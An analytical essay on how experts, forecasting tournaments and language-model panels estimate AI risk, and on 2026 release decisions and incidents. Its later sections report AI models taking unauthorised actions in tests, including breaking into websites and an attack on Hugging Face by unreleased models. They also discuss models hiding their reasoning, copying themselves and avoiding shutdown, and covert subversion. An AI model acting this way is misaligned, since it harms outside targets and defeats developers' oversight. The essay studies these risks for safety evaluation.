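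In the comments on discriminatory AI, one expert wanted to hold users more responsible than developers, and compared AI to a knife. The expert argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives, and criminals would switch to clubs. Others thought developers should carry most of the blame because they choose the training data. Another round of feedback might make some of these experts feel outnumbered, but it wouldn't give them evidence about who deserves the blame.

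The severity scale puts a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in" on one level. If two people each write 20% for that level, one may be thinking of a financial crisis and the other of a dictatorship. Their agreement would result partly from how the form groups outcomes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may not be equally bad.

### Nine experts and a ransomware gang

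SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked for more specific estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and had a human panel estimate one of them, in which criminals hold a small or medium-sized company's data to ransom. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The panel made two rounds of private estimates under the IDEA protocol, and people with good forecasting records led an online discussion between the rounds.

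The model splits the yearly damage into four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success breaks down further into the steps of an attack. To link these numbers to tests of AI systems, the researchers asked the experts to suppose that the attackers had an AI that could solve a particular hacking problem but nothing harder. The experts estimated each factor for that AI, then for AIs that could solve harder problems. Each expert made about 50 estimates and gave a range and a reason for every one.

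The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. This may be because nobody knows how many new criminals a better AI would attract. But the researchers point out that it could simply be because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If 40% of attacks already succeed, AI can make success at most two and a half times as likely, while the number of attackers could double or grow a hundredfold.

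Small differences between experts also multiply, so if one expert's estimate is twice another's on each of the four factors, her total is 16 times as high. In the combined human estimate, the mean total risk was above the 75th percentile, which happens when a few very high values pull the mean up. SaferAI gave all nine experts equal weight, so one expert with extreme views could have had a large effect on that mean.

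The researchers had no true values to compare the estimates with, but they looked for signs of carelessness or overconfidence. One expert seems to have overlooked the figure for attackers without AI and given an answer a third as high. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

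Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope the numbers will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. This seems to be the best reason for the exercise. Two people who say that AI poses a "significant" cyber risk can't easily discover that one expects more criminals and the other expects the same criminals to succeed more often. If both have filled in SaferAI's model, they can see this difference immediately by comparing their estimates.

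### Panels of language models

Nine experts gave SaferAI fifty estimates each, which covered only one of its nine risk models. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model play five different security experts. On the ransomware model, where SaferAI could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were as much as 70% lower. Their estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the humans'. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which one would expect from five characters played by the same language model, whether or not they were right.

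In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole procedure. Five simulated experts give estimates with reasons, another language model summarises them, and the five revise their answers. Each run takes minutes, so researchers can repeat it with different evidence more often than a human panel would tolerate.

Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. They hid one AI system's success rate and had a panel predict it from the other systems' results. Predictions from panels run on two leading models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems' rates.

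This shows that the panels could predict benchmark scores, but not that they could predict how much damage those AI systems would do, because researchers can't measure a change in the number of ransomware gangs as directly as they can measure a score. The test also used a single round of estimates, so it provides no evidence that the feedback rounds improve the estimates.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the panels' correlations fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Most of the panels' skill therefore came from knowing which systems were good. On BountyBench, which tests three types of task, one panel's correlation was 0.97 overall but averaged only 0.71 within each type. Some of the 0.97 came from knowing that patching a flaw is easier for AI than finding one.

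On one benchmark, the panels did worst when the hidden system was better than every system they had seen. This is the usual situation for a company judging its newest model. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say readers shouldn't treat these ranges as calibrated.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with human ones, including SaferAI's, and found agreement on most quantities. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark test, because the humans could be wrong as well. The simulated experts gave different estimates from the humans for one step of the ransomware attack, and their written reasons showed that the question could be read in two ways. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the estimates were consistent. A company could use such a panel to find ambiguous questions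 before its experts spend months on them.

### Where incidents can correct an estimate

SaferAI chose cybersecurity partly because it has a lot of data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to apply the same approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it worked much better for cyberattacks.

For both, the expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. With cyberattacks, people have observed all three. Companies report breaches, researchers catalogue software flaws, and AISI can count how often models take over its simulated networks. A badly wrong estimate will eventually conflict with the data. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues gives the example of a model predicting a tenfold rise in damage. If no rise appears in the yearly figures, the experts know they must review their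 assumptions.

Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that their frequency is effectively zero. No one has observed how often an attacker gets through every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts have to imagine how well a person with little training would do at a task that no such person is known to have completed. Their estimates may be sensible, but as Anterola and colleagues write, nobody can validate them against attacks that never happened.

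Even the structure of the biological model is in dispute. If every stage must succeed, the hardest stages limit the danger. For example, if a novice has a 50% chance of getting through the planning and a 1% chance of getting through everything else, the overall chance of success is 0.5%, and an AI that made the planning certain to succeed would raise it only to 1%. But a stage may have several routes. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues think some stages are like this, but leave the question open for a panel of experts.

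Several groups have studied parts of the biological problem. In a 2024 RAND experiment, teams planned attacks with or without a language model, and researchers found no significant difference in the plans' viability. But they scored whole plans, not separate stages. Anthropic's trials of expert uplift cover nearly all the laboratory work, but outsiders can't repeat them. Anterola and colleagues found no study that uses a method accepted across the field to estimate every stage against an explicit baseline.

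Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, as a model's ability to help people with limited skills or resources. But they agree only on the wording, and Anthropic has said its own wording was too vague for it to be confident whether a model had passed the threshold.

The advantage of cyber data is also easy to exaggerate. Anterola and colleagues calculate that giving the public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They base this on an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other main inputs, such as how much harm each type of attack does, are mostly their own illustrative guesses. An extra $68 billion would be hard to notice in a total that uncertain. Data on particular kinds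 of attack, such as ransomware payments, are more likely than the global total to reveal a mistake.

They propose a minimum threshold for cyberattacks that a model would reach by completing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, at least once in a fixed number of attempts under fixed conditions. This is a demonstration, so it doesn't depend on the dollar figures or require a panel. For biology, they propose a threshold that would depend on experts' estimates of how much AI helps with the hardest stages. They present it as a plan rather than a threshold a company could use today, because nobody has collected those estimates in a form they trust.

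### A report that leaves the disagreement in

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. The writers had the final say over the content, so a government could object to a finding but could not remove it.

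The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research, says how strong it is, and describes the different views where experts disagree. It does not collect rounds of estimates or combine them with a formula. For example, it reports that some experts think it implausible that humans will lose control of AI systems, while others think it likely enough to prepare for. A Delphi facilitator would instead give the panel's average probability, which may be a number that hardly anyone on the panel believes.

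A reader who sees "Some experts consider this implausible" doesn't learn whether there are five sceptics or fifty, or whether one side's probability is twice the other's or a thousand times. No future event can prove the statement wrong, either. SaferAI's nine experts gave numbers that may be badly mistaken, but a few years of ransomware reports could show which ones are.

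## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement

A forecast that ransomware payments will double next year is a judgement today, but anyone with the payment figures can check it a year later. Forecasting tournaments score people on such forecasts once the outcomes are known, whereas Cooke's model weights experts by their answers to separate seed questions.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

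Suppose Dana and Eli forecast whether criminals will exploit each of ten newly published software flaws within a month. Dana says 70% for every flaw and Eli says 95%. Criminals exploit seven of them. Dana's average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and Eli's is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27. Lower is better, so Eli did worse overall, although he beat Dana on seven of the ten questions. On a single flaw, he would probably have looked like the better forecaster.

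The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but writes *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* = *p*. Other rules can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, someone who believed 70% would do best by writing 100%.

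Nobody can score a forecast about the year 2100 until then. Researchers have therefore tried to make progress on long-run risks by having people argue until they agree, and by looking for earlier events that would indicate whose forecasts are more likely to be right.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants worked in teams on 172 questions. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

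Besides paying for accuracy, the institute offered bonuses for written reasons that persuaded others and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, it is testing whether people who predict their colleagues' views well are also reliable about the distant future.

The two groups finished far apart on AI. The figures for catastrophe include disasters with survivors.

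| Median forecast | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

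Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the answer. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

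Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the announcement. One said he had waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details of his own forecast. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

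The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people take extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups may come from who agreed to take part, though this doesn't make the experts wrong.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk, but this is not strong evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate. If people assume that others think as they do, anyone whose view is close to the typical one will predict the others well, whether or not the typical view is correct.

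The form of the question may also affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter for a figure like 0.38%.

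### Looking for cruxes

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a decisive test together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject and were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had suggested many of this second group.

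The new project addressed several complaints about the tournament. Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so it is hard to blame the disagreement on people not having heard the arguments.

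Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this shift had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project started.

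The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions about the next few years whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it were.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

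Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and ranked the pairs by how much the answer would help. The median pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned (both pseudonyms).

| | Forecast of catastrophe now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

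Blake put the chance that METR would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a single estimate of 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than today's. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the pair's disagreement.

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will both worry more, but Yael's forecast will rise much more than Blake's, leaving them further apart than before. They are expected to get closer only because METR will probably find nothing, which would reassure Yael.

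Probability theory also limits how far a sceptic can expect any crux to move her. If her forecasts are consistent, her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Suppose she now says 0.1%. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that new evidence would push her above 1%, that possibility alone would make the average higher than 0.1%. So however good the questions are, she must expect most evidence to leave her forecast roughly unchanged.

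### When people trust only their own side

Each group would learn the most from finding out whether people like them had changed their minds. For the sceptics, the question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would say that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If the researchers did say so, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

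Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would see a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. This is sensible if the people they trust change their minds independently, rather than because they all read the same essay.

Some much-discussed subjects hardly affected either side's forecasts. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast after learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, or whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

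The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both were around 90% confident that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a 50% fall in population, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. But the groups disagreed about when AI would take over from humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics expected this around 2450 and the concerned group around 2045.

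These dates reflected more general disagreements. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted evidence of an AI system doing something dangerous.

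Even then, a demonstration might not settle the matter, because everyone could accept METR's result and still draw opposite conclusions from it. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have the abilities in METR's question "only barely", and that finding them would lead people to improve their safeguards. Some concerned participants would have been less worried after a positive finding, because it would show that the tests worked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study noticed that a model might meet one of the criteria either by copying itself within an ordinary system or by breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

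### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
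| Its score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If so, together they were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they all reflect a single surprise about that speed, the factor is between 2 and 4.

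The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, the experts more so. Experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect fast progress in whatever they study, which would explain why their forecasts were better than the superforecasters' on AI but worse on carbon capture. Four AI results are too few to rule this out.

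Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

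The more accurate forecasters did not share a view about long-run risk, although the institute had hoped they would. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of each of the various risks for 2100. However, the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they might not reveal a link between being right about AI in 2025 and being right about it in 2100.

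### Experts who were behind the present

In the institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, experts predicted that AI would reach a certain benchmark result in the future. Tests soon showed that it already had. Because the mistake was about the present, a test could correct it without years of waiting. The result did not show how much such a model would help an amateur. Researchers have to measure that in a trial like the one with novices in a laboratory.

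In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a standing panel of 339 experts, who answer new questions about once a month. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as an AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

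The first of these forecasts is partly about a future consensus, because the institute will decide whether it came true by asking the panel. If the panel is slow to recognise such an AI, the institute will record its arrival late. The same weakness affects a tournament question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A question about a benchmark score avoids this problem but matters less to somebody worried about extinction.

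### From short-run answers to long-run disputes

More of the tournament's questions will get answers in 2030, and some people hope that such results will eventually settle the argument about AI and extinction. They have some grounds for this, since forecasters who have underestimated AI progress four times have good reason to expect faster progress from now on. Better questions may also help. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers should be more informative about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies on some types of question, though they were far less accurate than the experts' two-year forecasts.

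But a superforecaster can admit being wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad and still think it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. Progress in mathematics is much stronger evidence about how soon AI will be powerful than about what a powerful AI would do, and the two groups disagreed just as strongly about the second question.

Different starting points make this worse. A *prior* is the probability someone assigns before seeing the new evidence. Suppose a sceptic's prior for catastrophe is 0.1% and a worried colleague's is 25%. They then learn of something alarming and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise, so both multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of 1%. The colleague's go from 1:3 to 10:3, or 77%. The gap between their probabilities has tripled, even though they responded to the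 evidence in the same way.

The sceptic would need three independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach 50%, and by then the colleague would be almost certain. With enough evidence, two people will eventually converge whatever their priors, provided they agree about how to interpret it and neither started at exactly zero. But nobody can be sure that three such warnings would come before the catastrophe.

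Reassuring evidence would close the gap more quickly. Evidence ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one would lower the colleague's estimate from 25% to about 3%, while the sceptic's, already very low, could fall only slightly. A few quiet years would be much less reassuring, because most people who worry about AI didn't expect a catastrophe by 2030. If METR found nothing by then, Yael's estimate would fall by only about three and a half percentage points.

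The catastrophe can happen only once, so its outcome cannot show whether a 20% forecast was well calibrated. The median sceptic gave a 99.88% chance that it would not happen by the end of 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 80%. If it does not happen, an outsider who had trusted both equally should favour the sceptic by only about 5 to 4, even after nearly eighty years. If it does happen, the evidence would favour the concerned participant by about 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to use it.

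Companies have to make many shorter-term forecasts, which they could score. Three months after its survey about Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have checked which employees had been right, provided it had decided beforehand what counted as replacing a junior researcher. But a Brier score requires a numerical probability, and "unlikely" doesn't give one. If the survey had asked for percentages, Anthropic would by now have the start of a record of whose judgement to trust.

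## Release decisions, incidents and outside assessment

Suppose an AI company had forecasters with such a good record that everyone accepted their probabilities. Two reviewers could still disagree about whether to release a model. Both accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the release will cause serious harm. The first thinks the harm would be 500 times as large as the benefit. The expected harm is therefore half the benefit (500 × 0.001 = 0.5), so she would release the model. The second thinks the harm would be 5,000 times as large as the benefit. That makes the expected harm five times the benefit, so he would hold the model back.

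If a reviewer thinks the harm from releasing a model would be *k* times as bad as the benefits are good, she should release it only if the probability of harm is below 1/*k*. A reviewer who puts *k* at 500 therefore has a limit of 1 in 500, and one who puts it at 5,000 has a limit of 1 in 5,000. If new evidence convinced both that the probability was 1 in 10,000, they would agree to release the model, and at 1 in 100 they would agree not to. Evidence can therefore sometimes settle a release decision without changing anybody's values, but only if it moves the probability outside the range between the two limits. Experts can rarely tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 for a kind of harm that has never happened.

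A risk that looks acceptable for one release may not look acceptable across many. If companies make fifty releases in total, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5%, but no single company decides on all fifty.

### Whose values should count

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on these risks, alone or with a colleague. A company pays for only some of its mistakes, which weakens the argument that it should decide because it knows its model best and pays when it is wrong. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and be worth another $3 billion to its customers, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the total benefit. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and on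 average it profits from the release.

Legal liability makes companies consider some of the harm they cause others, up to what they can pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to be liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, but doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees.

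Another position is that whoever makes the decision should base it on the sum of everyone's gains and losses. This would stop the release in the example. But it could also allow a company to put some people in serious danger for small gains to many others, which seems unfair if the people in danger never agreed to it.

A third position is that the people who would bear the risk should decide. In comments to the US standards agency, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, referred to a level of risk "that citizens are willing to accept". Giving every citizen a veto would block even ordinary products such as cars, so in practice this usually means letting elected governments decide. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield takes this view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and wants governments to set enforceable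 limits. However, a government answers only to its own voters, and an AI disaster could easily harm people in other countries.

It seems right that public institutions should set the acceptable level of risk, since the public would bear most of the harm. Companies would still have to supply evidence of how much risk their models pose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can make the risk very small by building carefully. That may be true, but he accepts that the risk will never be zero, so someone has to decide what level is acceptable.

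### Three decisions and a dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI released Astra, which had just reached the company's Critical category for cybersecurity by producing working exploits. OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It was concerned about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by these terms. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought the decision was obviously right, just as a carmaker obviously shouldn't sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But all brakes fail sometimes, so carmakers need a standard for how often failure is acceptable.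 Baronchelli also noted that the information from OpenAI didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

On 24 November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The article draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources and doesn't count the employees on each side, so it is good evidence that people inside the companies disagree, but not of how many hold each view.

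One proposal was to use future models only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, supports this point because unreleased models carried it out. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic also announced in November that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January 2027. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called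 six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The reasons people gave, or would need, for each of these positions include things they observed, things they estimated and things they valued.

| Position | Finding | Estimate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release Astra with limits | It built working exploits | The limits will stop enough attackers | The remaining risk is worth taking |
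| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short in safety tests | It could do harm with real files and accounts | Its failures were too frequent or serious to accept |
| Stop training new models | Internal models have hidden their reasoning, according to sources | Nobody will find a way to control them in time | Avoiding this danger matters more than the benefits |
| Delay pretraining | Rivals are usually only months behind | Extra work will make theft and misalignment less likely | "A higher standard of safety" is worth the lost time |

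Outsiders could check few of the findings, and none leads to a decision without the other two columns. Amodei promised to extend the delay if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He also said the company had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more. An auditor could count those employees, but whether their work is satisfactory will remain a matter of judgement unless Anthropic specifies in advance what they have to achieve.

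### What the incidents proved

Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that AI models took actions during tests that their developers had not planned or had prohibited. Daily Sabah reports that some models broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. The logs of these incidents are enough to prove that AI agents sometimes take unauthorised actions against real targets.

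The frequency of this behaviour is harder to estimate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But a run tests for this behaviour only if the model could have reached the outside world. If only 600 of the runs had allowed that, for example, the rate among them would be 1 in 100. Four of the six runs also affected the same organisation, so the six are not independent evidence.

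The logs may also not show why the models acted as they did. Claude's task was to find a "flag", a piece of text that proves success in a hacking exercise. Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access but had set no limits on where it could look. A model might continue because it mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, or it might continue despite recognizing that the company is real, which is a worse problem. Two reviewers could agree on every action in the log and disagree about which of these happened.

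Investigators can struggle even when they have access. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days there in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

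California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court can establish whether the 80 incidents happened, but it will have to interpret "loss of control", and the claim about the company's culture is even harder to prove. If the case goes to trial, a judge or jury will have to reach a verdict despite these difficulties.

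The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The August report covers events only up to 15 July, so the change can't reflect anything that happened later that summer. The labels also don't show whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. The incidents proved that models can cross boundaries, but it is a matter of judgement how much a break-in with no serious consequences should raise the estimated risk of a catastrophe.

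Future incident counts will be hard to interpret because companies are monitoring more. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. If the number of reported incidents rises, the models may be behaving worse, or the companies may be detecting more of what happens.

A method ecologists use to count fish could help estimate how many incidents go unfound. Suppose two teams search the same logs separately. The first finds 20 incidents and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which means there were about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they probably missed about five. The true number is likely to be higher if some incidents are hard for both teams to find.

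### Safety cases

Incidents show where a developer's confidence was misplaced. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Critics can examine its claims one at a time. For example, METR reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. An example of the model reliably hiding its reasoning on such a task would disprove the first claim, however good the rest of the report was.

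Two such claims can give less protection together than they seem to. Suppose a disaster requires both to be false, and each has a 10% chance of being false. If they are independent, the chance that both are false is 1%. But much of the evidence about a model's goals comes from watching what it writes and does, and a model that can hide its reasoning may also hide its goals. If the second claim had a 40% chance of being false when the first was false, the chance that both were false would be 4%.

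Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. These include that the developers have thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger, and that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't yet be well justified. If so, an honest safety case for a powerful model may have gaps that nobody knows how to fill, and it is useful to learn that before a release.

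Outside reviewers can tell stronger cases from weaker ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but it was much more critical of the company's case on automated research, which relied on the staff survey. Mowshowitz supports requiring such reports but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company couldn't game.

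### Four claims about subversion

In November, OpenAI agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months and assess four claims. Mowshowitz quotes the list from the announcement. In slightly different words, the claims are:

- OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions.
- Even strong tests can't get the models to attempt it.
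- No model has tried it while working inside OpenAI.
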